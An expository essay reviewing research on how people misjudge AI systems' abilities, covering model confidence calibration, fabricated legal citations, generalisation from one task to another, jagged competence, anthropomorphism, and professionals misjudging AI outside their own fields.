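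Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved mathematical research problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems that remained after checks, but it solved 9. Solving nine open problems is impressive, and choosing problems by their estimates favours estimates that happen to be too high. The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model solved 24% of the problems it rated at 75% or above, and 7% of the others.

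A model's estimates of its own chance of success don't necessarily become more accurate as it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for this estimate after every step of long programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they progressed. An agent's progress reports are therefore weak evidence that it will finish the task.

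Some recent models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as a human volunteer. Five did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% every time. A user who learns to rely on one model's stated confidence could be badly misled by another's.

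A model may contain the information needed to warn users that an answer is unreliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of its accuracy, which its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People who rate answers during training prefer detailed explanations, so training may favour convincing text. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, one word at a time, and the most likely continuation of an answer is text that supports it. They did not test either idea directly.

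The tone of an answer can also affect how much people trust their own judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their judgement rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved.

### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers have filed citations to cases that don't exist, even though they have good reasons to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, an attorney filed a brief with citations and quotations invented by a chatbot, and the court imposed a sanction. Legal citations are persuasive because they are so specific, but a language model can produce party names, a court, a year and a page number in the right format for a case that doesn't exist.

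Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court cases involving content invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 4 June 2026 it held 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The average rose from about three new cases a day between June and December to about five a day since then.

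These numbers could reflect more lawyers using AI, or courts and opposing lawyers getting better at spotting fake cases, so they don't show that lawyers are becoming more credulous. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because the number of filings that used AI and contained no errors is unknown. It is also unclear from the cases whether a lawyer believed the citations were real or doubted them and filed the brief anyway, which would be a reliance error.

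Specialised tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. Some legal research products search a collection of real documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false information in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers. It also reports that one US state changed its court rules to require verification that authorities cited in filings exist.

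### When people trust good advice too little

People also reject AI advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants got only 49.8% right, although copying the AI every time would have scored about 76% if its record held up. Participants who were surer of their initial answer were less likely to switch. Explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues also found.

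Older research also found that people are reluctant to follow advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people who receive advice typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when moving halfway would be more accurate. Qi and Wang cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human. But Jones and colleagues found that students followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. Whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on how sure they already are and whether they can see its errors.

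### Which findings hold for the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues on a 2026 model, so the current size of both gaps is unknown. The calibration gap may well have shrunk or reversed. For example, someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right overestimates a model that is right 55% of the time by 25 points, but underestimates one that is right 95% of the time by 15 points. Nobody has cleanly replicated the effect of long explanations either, and Jones and colleagues used a model from early 2025.

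In newer tests of models' stated confidence, by Sánchez and by Khaitan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sol Ultra were clearly overconfident. Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy in Sánchez's tests. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people accepted a 2026 model's wrong answers and became more confident as a result, but they didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right. When a model makes fewer mistakes, its users have fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

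## Inferring ability on one task from success on another

People also judge an AI system by what they have seen it do on other tasks. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a physics problem may then give it a tax form, though they have never seen it complete one. The argument that this habit leads to overestimation has three premises:

1. Among people, skill at a hard task usually comes with skill at easier related tasks.
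2. People apply the same rule to AI.
3. AI competence is jagged, so the rule is much less reliable for AI.

If all three are true, someone who sees an AI succeed at something hard will often expect too much of it on easier work.

### Why the rule works for people

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the rule, in which the chance of success on a task rises with a person's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Exam designers use similar models to score standardised tests. In such a model, solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, because weak students rarely manage it, and failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability.

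Suppose a teacher has a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. Weak students solve 60% and 5%. The teacher sees the student attempt one problem and uses Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence:

| What the teacher sees | Expected success on the next easy problem | Expected success on the next hard problem |
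|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 78% | 23% |
| Student solves a hard problem | 91% | 36% |
| Student solves an easy problem | 81% | 26% |
| Student fails a hard problem | 74% | 19% |
| Student fails an easy problem | 64% | 9% |

These expectations are right for a student. But if the teacher applies them to an AI that solves 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones, they are wrong. After seeing the AI solve a hard problem, the teacher expects it to solve 91% of easy ones, which is 25 points too high. After seeing it fail an easy problem, the teacher expects it to solve 9% of hard ones, which is 57 points too low. So the same rule can lead the teacher to overestimate or underestimate the AI, depending on which task the teacher sees.

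The rule that whoever is better at one task is better at all of them has exceptions among people too. A brilliant mathematician may spell badly, for example. People allow for this by generalising mainly between subjects they consider related.

### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied human generalisation, their term for how people carry their judgement of a language model from one question to another. Online participants read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks that covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

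In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs that did change estimates, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would have this effect, and used more pairs of that kind in the next stage. The data are therefore good for studying how people generalise, but can't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

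The researchers then tested several prediction methods on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81. A method that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. People's inferences therefore follow regular patterns that depend on the questions' subjects. A wrong answer in chemistry, for instance, was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom didn't change their expectations about arithmetic.

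Some of these inferences were reasonable but wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model made by Meta, correctly tracked which positions three players held during a football match. People who saw this raised their estimate of its chance of answering an almost identically worded question about the same players swapping positions, but it got that one wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on maths problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder, but the drop was only about half as steep for ChatGPT. Participants lowered their estimates of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail a problem that was easy for people, and raised them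 more after seeing it solve one that was hard for people. So people do use human difficulty to judge AI's ability, but less strongly than they use it to judge other people's.

### The general intelligence bias

In one respect, people expect AI ability to be even more uniform than human ability. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) mention a "general intelligence bias", a tendency to see an AI as a single, unified intelligence, in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe the original evidence, an experiment from January 2023, in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*.

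In that experiment, 203 online workers in the United States each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each estimate, and the rest never did.

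Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback brought these expectations closer to the truth. Even then, participants expected the AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than another person's, although AI and human scores actually varied by about the same amount. When a weak AI did badly in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics. They had already underestimated it at maths and video games, so their new estimates for those topics were less accurate.

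The participants did notice differences between topics. A statistical model that allowed a separate opinion of the AI for each topic fitted their answers better than one with a single opinion of its general ability. But their estimates were still too close together after 16 sets. The experiment also suggests that people don't think of an AI simply as another person. In the group without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done badly too, but hardly lowered their estimate for the AI.

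The models in this experiment were older than ChatGPT, and trivia is a narrow test. A more recent case from an American emergency call centre shows the harm that assuming uniform ability could cause. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a service that lets people text 911 and automatically translates their messages, with 55 languages advertised. In September 2025, two staff members of a local refugee organisation tried it in Arabic and Nepali, and both had problems. The Arabic version worked only with formal standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. The Nepali version required the Devanagari script, but local Nepali speakers almost always text in Latin letters.

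The call centre had received no test results from its supplier. Someone who saw the service handle a message in Spanish would have had little reason to suspect a problem with Nepali. Court and colleagues also blame the word "AI" for making quite different systems sound as if they had the same abilities.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

People who generalise too broadly form mistaken beliefs about a model and use it for the wrong tasks. Benchmarks don't measure this, because their questions are the same whatever people believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a better model gets worse results because people use it this way.

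Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus that students learn first, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it 100 arithmetic problems, and gets 100 right answers. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do all of maths, and gives it 100 problems of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67%.

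The second model produced 100 more right answers, so it is still the better one if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. In medicine, a wrong answer could easily do more harm, and the user would then have been better off with the first model.

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's beliefs matched the real performance of eight models. For each question, they used BERT to estimate how likely people would think the model was to succeed, given its answer to an earlier question. If the model was right, the score was that probability. If the model was wrong, the score was the probability people gave to failure, multiplied by a weight that reflects the cost of mistakes. A weight of 1 suits a person who would use the model whenever they think it more than 50% likely to be right, and a weight of 99 suits someone who requires 99%. Finally, they divided the total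 by the highest possible score, so that perfect beliefs would score 1. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

| Model | User requires 50% | User requires 90% | User requires 95% | User requires 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

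When mistakes matter little, people's beliefs about what a model can do fit GPT-4 best of the eight models, but when mistakes matter a great deal, they fit GPT-4 worst and the small, weak Alpaca best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The result is suggestive, but the gaps in the last column are tiny. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of success on those. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the benefit of making fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 makes far fewer mistakes than Alpaca, it will mislead people less often overall, even if each of its mistakes is slightly harder to foresee. The beliefs in the table are also BERT's predictions for 500 randomly sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study handed work to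 a model and experienced the consequences.

### Where AI ability departs from human ability

The argument also depends on AI failing at things people would expect it to do. In the experiment on maths problems, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) solved 82% and the average person 67%, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a model that solves nearly everything would rarely fail in ways that surprise people.

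On some visual tasks, however, AI models were still far worse than people in July 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the loops in a tangle, with five examples of each. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 9 of the 85 examples, and Claude Fable 5, which is excellent at reasoning and coding, solved 3. None of the six ever counted the loops correctly. The models also tended to succeed on different examples, so seeing one model solve a puzzle is poor evidence that another can. The test is small, and newer models have come out since, but it shows a gap that would be hard to guess from a system's work in mathematics.

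In the best-known experiment on the subject, conducted in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, and let some of them use GPT-4. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), uses "frontier" to mean the line between tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it does harm. Two tasks that look equally difficult to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it.

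About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, in 18 steps. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster, and human graders rated their work more than 30% higher. The other half had to tell a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this task to lie outside GPT-4's ability, and revised it several times in pretests until it did. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed the answer. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a look back at the study by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly and missed the clue in the interviews. The consultants' results on this task were:

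| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. (The paper's abstract gives this as 19%, but the relative drop is about 23%.) They could have ignored the AI and done the work themselves. The lesson in prompting seems to have made things worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be chance. The graders, who didn't know which brand was right, rated the arguments of consultants with AI as more coherent, even when the conclusion was wrong.

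The experiment supports the claim that AI ability is uneven in ways professionals can't easily see. It's weaker evidence that success on one task caused the excessive trust on another. Each consultant did only one of the two assignments, so those who worked on the brands hadn't just seen GPT-4 help with the shoes. They may have trusted it because of successes at work in the preceding months, or because its analysis read well.

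The study used a single task built to defeat GPT-4, so it also can't show how often consultants meet such tasks. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, admits in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that it wasn't easy to find a task at which good consultants would reliably beat the AI. The figures describe GPT-4 in spring 2023, and there seems to be no published repetition with a newer model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve, so a current model may well find the clue in the interviews.

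### Talking like a person

People can also overestimate an AI they have never seen do anything difficult, because it talks like a person. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program called ELIZA, which *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) describes as imitating a psychotherapist with simple scripted replies. It picked out key words in what the user typed and turned them into a question or a request to say more. Some users thought it understood them.

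Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define the ELIZA effect as attributing more understanding, empathy or intelligence to a program than its mechanisms justify. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever question whether the term fits modern chatbots, arguing that the impression of a mind soon fades in a conversation with ELIZA but lasts through a long one with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that consistent performance doesn't prove that the user is right about what produces it. Better conversation could make the effect stronger.

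Part of this dispute is about minds, and a belief about a chatbot's mind isn't necessarily a belief about its abilities. Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, meaning having beliefs and desires of one's own. A user who thinks a chatbot is lonely may still judge accurately how well it does arithmetic. In a passage quoted in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Weizenbaum rejects computer psychotherapists as immoral, whether or not they are technically feasible. But beliefs about minds and beliefs about abilities are often connected. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be better at tasks that call for human intelligence.

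*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way language models are presented changes what people believe about them. The 470 participants were American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group saw no video. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.

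A second study of 604 people, nine months later, had the same result. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Five minutes of explanation can therefore change both beliefs and behaviour, at least for a short time. The ratings are about mental life, though, so a higher rating doesn't by itself mean that someone overestimates what the model can do.

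Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect on decisions. Their 117 participants repeatedly chose a person or an AI to solve maths problems, which were either blue or green, and learned each time whether the one they chose had succeeded. People succeeded on 78% of blue problems and 23% of green ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. For half of the participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as an active agent. The other half used a "black box" with none of these features.

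After 60 choices, each participant settled on a final plan. In the human-like version, 34% gave every problem to the AI and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box version. The groups were small, and because several features changed at once, it's unclear which one mattered. Giving everything to the AI was also a fairly small mistake. Its success rate is 66%, compared with 72% for the best plan and about 50% for giving everything to people.

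### When one silly mistake lowers the estimate

Reasoning from human ability can also make people underestimate an AI. ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management at the Wharton business school, according to research that Dreyfuss and Raux cite, but couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". ChatGPT's skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of its skill at the other, so the counting failure was a poor reason to think the pass was a fluke or a trick. People could easily think so anyway, because a person who couldn't count letters would hardly pass the course.

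People may change their expectations of an AI more readily after a mistake than after a success. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate a 46% chance that people would do so after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A mistake on a basic question can lower expectations on a complex one, but a right answer usually doesn't change them. Seymour and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early later underestimated it.

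Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children, to test how people react to silly mistakes. They collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing and received answers that parents rated as equally useless. One answer in each pair was an understandable mistake, and the other was strange. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, explaining where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while recommending baby food is a strange one.

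A group of 451 current or expecting parents saw understandable mistakes by a chatbot, and another 454 saw strange ones. Strange mistakes reduced parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust in it 75% more. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) then used it, so that difference rests on very few cases.

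Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who gave up on it because of one strange answer probably missed good advice. They may not have been entirely unreasonable, though. The study shows that a chatbot can make strange mistakes and still be highly accurate overall, but not that it is as good as a chatbot that makes only understandable mistakes.

Users don't always blame the AI when it fails. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people, mostly young women, use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to look up health information and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for wording the request badly. A user who does this can see many failures without lowering their opinion of the system. Sometimes the user is right, and a clearer request would have worked.

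Dreyfuss and Raux also used their model to examine how people adopt AI as it improves. In the model, people who judge AI by human standards wait too long before using it, because its mistakes on easy tasks put them off. Once they accept it, they use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. An organisation could therefore underestimate AI one year and overestimate it the next without changing how it judges AI.

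### From a first success to the final goal

People may also expect a system that has done a small part of a job to do the whole job before long. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the full goal. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky.

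Machine translation is an early example. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Some of the researchers expected the general problem to be solved within a few years. It took decades, and the systems that eventually worked learned to translate from huge collections of text, not from more words and rules.

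Language models are a later and better example for the optimists' case. Developers trained successive models with far more text and computing power each time, then gave them further training. In 2019 the best of them could write a few readable paragraphs. Anyone who concluded then that larger versions would one day prove important theorems was right, even though they were reasoning in the way Dreyfus criticised.

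The optimists were right about the path from readable paragraphs to mathematics. Readable paragraphs alone were weak evidence that models would later do mathematics, but researchers could also measure how performance improved as models grew, and it improved fairly steadily. Dreyfus argued that a successful first step is weak evidence that a project will succeed. That doesn't imply the project will fail, so his argument didn't justify his doubt that AI was possible at all.

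A video of a robot folding a shirt shows only that the robot can fold that shirt. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index finding that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. To judge whether robots will soon run a household, a viewer would need to know how quickly that success rate is rising, and whether it is rising on chores the robots haven't practised.

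## Judging AI outside one's own field

People notice more of an AI's mistakes in subjects they know well, and this affects what they learn from watching it work. Some writers argue that people in each profession therefore come to think AI can do every job but their own. Swizec's *GeLLMan amnesia* describes a chief executive who thinks AI can replace the engineers, and engineers who think it can replace the chief executive.

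Another possible reason for such opinions is that AI is much better at some kinds of work than at others, and people who do the work it is best at may expect too much of it elsewhere.

### From newspapers to chatbots

The name is a pun on the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect", which the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described in a speech. Someone reads a newspaper story on a subject they know well and finds it full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the foreign news, as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. For the physicist Murray Gell-Mann the subject was physics, and for Crichton it was show business. Crichton admitted that he used Gell-Mann's name because a famous name would make the effect sound more important.

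Crichton had no data on the effect. His speech attacked media speculation, and he joked at the start that he would not support any of his own views with facts. He also thought the effect was limited to the media, because in ordinary life people soon stop believing someone who keeps lying to them.

It isn't clear whether people who catch a chatbot in a mistake go on trusting its other answers, as they might with a newspaper, or start to doubt them, as they might with an unreliable friend. Different journalists write the physics story and the foreign news, so a bad physics story is fairly weak evidence against the rest of the paper. One model writes all of a chatbot's answers, so a mistake in one subject is a better reason to doubt the others, although it is a weaker reason than a person's mistake would be, because a model's abilities are more uneven. People do sometimes carry their doubts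 from one subject to another, as participants did in a trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, but the researchers had told them the AI's scores. Without scores, people can base their doubts only on the errors they notice themselves.

The idea has spread mainly among people who write about software. Nielsen applied it to AI in 2025 in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, the programmer James Bennett suggests that people need a word for the belief that language models will take over every field except one's own. He limits his comments to programming because he doesn't know other fields well enough to judge.

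### How missed errors change the estimate

Suppose an AI gets 20% of its answers wrong in every field. A person who uses it notices 80% of its errors in their own field and 10% elsewhere. For every 100 answers, the person's experience looks like this:

| | Own field | Another field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers the person notices | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong answers the person accepts | 4 | 18 |
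| All answers the person accepts | 84 | 98 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5% | 18% |

If an AI fails 20% of the time in every field, and people notice 80% of its failures in their own field but only 10% in others, it will seem to fail 16% of the time in their own field and 2% elsewhere. A lawyer would then think AI was nearly ready to replace accountants but far from ready to replace lawyers, and an accountant would think the opposite. Both would also slightly overestimate the AI in their own field, because they miss a fifth of its failures there.

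"Amnesia" is a slightly misleading name, because the lawyer in this example has forgotten nothing. She treats the accounting errors she noticed as all the errors there were. She could correct her estimate by dividing the error rate she noticed by the share of errors she expects to notice (2% ÷ 10% = 20%), but people rarely know what share they miss. A cruder correction is to assume that the AI fails as often in accounting as in law. This gives 16%, which is much closer to the truth than 2%, but it would be a bad correction if the AI really were better at accounting.

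The 80% and 10% figures are invented, and real specialists may notice far fewer than 80% of errors. If they notice only 20% in their own field, the AI seems to fail 4% of the time there and 2% elsewhere, and most of the contrast disappears. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group were working in their own field when GPT-4 led many of them to choose the wrong brand. The lawyers who filed invented cases knew how to look them up but didn't. Steyvers and colleagues also found that participants who thought they knew a subject misjudged GPT-3.5 about as badly as those who didn't, though people who feel they know school biology aren't necessarily biologists.

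### The parts of a job that outsiders don't see

Even someone who could spot every error might think other people's jobs were easier to automate. Outsiders usually see what a job produces and little of the work behind it. Swizec borrows a comparison from the essayist Paul Graham, who wrote that the edges of a field of knowledge look smooth from a distance but are full of gaps up close.

As an example from programming, Bennett cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who suggested in *The Mythical Man-Month* that writing code takes only about a sixth of the time spent on a software task, with planning and testing taking the rest. Someone who watches an AI write the code may therefore think they have seen it do nearly the whole job, when they have seen about a sixth of it. Bennett spends most of his working time finding out what people want, writing specifications and reviewing work. He adds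 that an AI that generates the skeleton of a web application will impress people who don't know that a tool called Rails could do this twenty years ago.

Software engineering also tests the belief that an AI that can do the visible part of a job can do the whole job. According to the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, many people hoped or feared a year ago that software engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached roughly that point, and they still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and humans to keep the hard-to-describe work between those tasks. People know about this work in their own jobs but can easily overlook it in other people's.

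Surveys find that people make an exception for themselves. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 65% of American adults expected robots and computers to do much of the work now done by people within 50 years, yet 80% of workers expected their own job to exist in its current form. Both beliefs could be true, but if machines took over even a third of jobs, some of that 80% would be wrong. The survey predates today's chatbots, and it asked about jobs, not abilities. A worker may expect a machine to be able to do her job and still expect a law or a loyal employer to protect it.

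People who work most closely with AI don't seem to make this exception. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, Anthropic's staff and people who work in technology gave higher estimates of how much of their own work AI could do by 2030 than people in skilled trades did. If missing AI's errors in other fields were the whole explanation, technology workers would expect less of AI in their own field, so something else must be affecting their opinions. Sacher and colleagues didn't ask how much of other people's work AI could do, so these respondents may still think other jobs are easier to automate.

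### Why AI is unusually good at code

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy tried to explain the growing gap between people who are amazed by AI and people who laugh at it. In his view, the amazed group pays for the best agents, uses them for programming, mathematics or research, and has watched them finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks. Willison quotes Karpathy's two reasons why the gains in such work are unusually large.

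His technical reason concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them. It is much harder to write a program that scores a letter of advice to someone going through a divorce.

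His other reason is that businesses pay more for help with technical work, so AI companies put most of their effort into it. Karpathy thinks chatbots have improved less dramatically at searching, writing and giving advice, which are what many people use them for.

Easy checking also helps after training. *Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* points out that a coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. A legal agent would have to hold a mock trial or call a judge, and a mistake in court is hard to undo. Programmers therefore see a coding agent's work after tests have removed many of its errors, while a legal agent's clients would have little such protection. A legal agent can automatically check whether a cited case exists, but not whether a judge will find the argument persuasive.

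A programmer who expects the same performance in law or medicine makes a mistake of human generalisation. This can happen even if the programmer notices every error AI makes in code. In practice, the two causes can add up. Suppose AI gets 5% of programming answers and 20% of medical answers wrong, and that a programmer and a doctor each notice 80% of errors in their own field and 10% in the other's:

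| | Programming | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Error rate the programmer sees | 4% | 2% |
| Error rate the doctor sees | 0.5% | 16% |

The programmer thinks AI is excellent at both programming and medicine, and underestimates its medical error rate by 18 points. The doctor thinks AI is nearly perfect at programming, and underestimates its error rate there by only 4.5 points. If the real rates are similar, technology workers will overestimate AI in other fields by more than other professionals do.

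The programmer in this example still sees slightly more errors in programming than in medicine. AI would look better at programming to this person only if its error rate there were below 2.5%, less than an eighth of its rate in medicine.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving programmers and doctors the same AI answers about programming and medicine, with errors the researchers already know, and asking each group to estimate the error rates. If missed errors matter more, each profession will rate AI lower in its own field, but if real differences in ability matter more, both will rate it higher in the same field. No published experiment seems to have tested the missed-errors explanation in this way. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which lay people and specialists judge the same answers.

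### How lay readers and specialists rate the same answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health platform. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers and placed 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. Members of the public read a mixture of doctors' and AI answers without knowing who had written which.

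The lay readers found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow the advice. They also couldn't tell who had written an answer. They guessed right about half the time, and their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Length doesn't explain these results, because all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words.

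These results fit the missed-errors explanation, but they somewhat exaggerate the danger. The low-accuracy group included answers that most physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of its answers were wrong. Readers also rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' answers, which suggests that they had some sense of quality. The model was an early one, and a current model would probably give far fewer low-accuracy answers.

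In a smaller study of newer chatbots, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated the same replies to the kinds of questions patients ask. The lay people rated all the chatbots favourably and about equally. They trusted Gemini's replies more when the physicians scored them as more accurate. With ChatGPT, they found the more accurate and complete replies harder to understand, so a patient who preferred the clearest reply would sometimes have picked a worse one.

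There is less evidence about law. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), people who weren't told who wrote the legal advice they read were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. A second experiment, with 78 participants, found the same. In a third, 110 people told the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so they may have preferred the model's style even though they could partly recognise it. The experiments didn't include lawyers' ratings of the same advice, so we can't tell from them whether the preference was a mistake.

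*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found nearly equal trust among medical and other readers, but it probably included too few ratings from medical readers to be useful evidence about specialists. It collected 49 ratings of simplified answers about diabetes from ten people, half of whom had a medical background. Average trust was 4.00 out of 5 among the medical readers and 4.02 among the others. The answers named their sources, which may have reassured both groups. Average ease of understanding was 3.50 for medical readers, 4.78 for the others and 4.76 overall. The overall average is so close to that of the non-medical readers that, unless one of these figures is a misprint, medical readers gave only one or two of the 49 ratings.

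### Do specialists judge AI fairly?

Studies of this kind usually treat the specialist's opinion as the truth, but specialists may have reasons to underrate AI. A radiologist, for example, may be reluctant to say that a program reads X-rays well, because that implies a hospital might need fewer radiologists.

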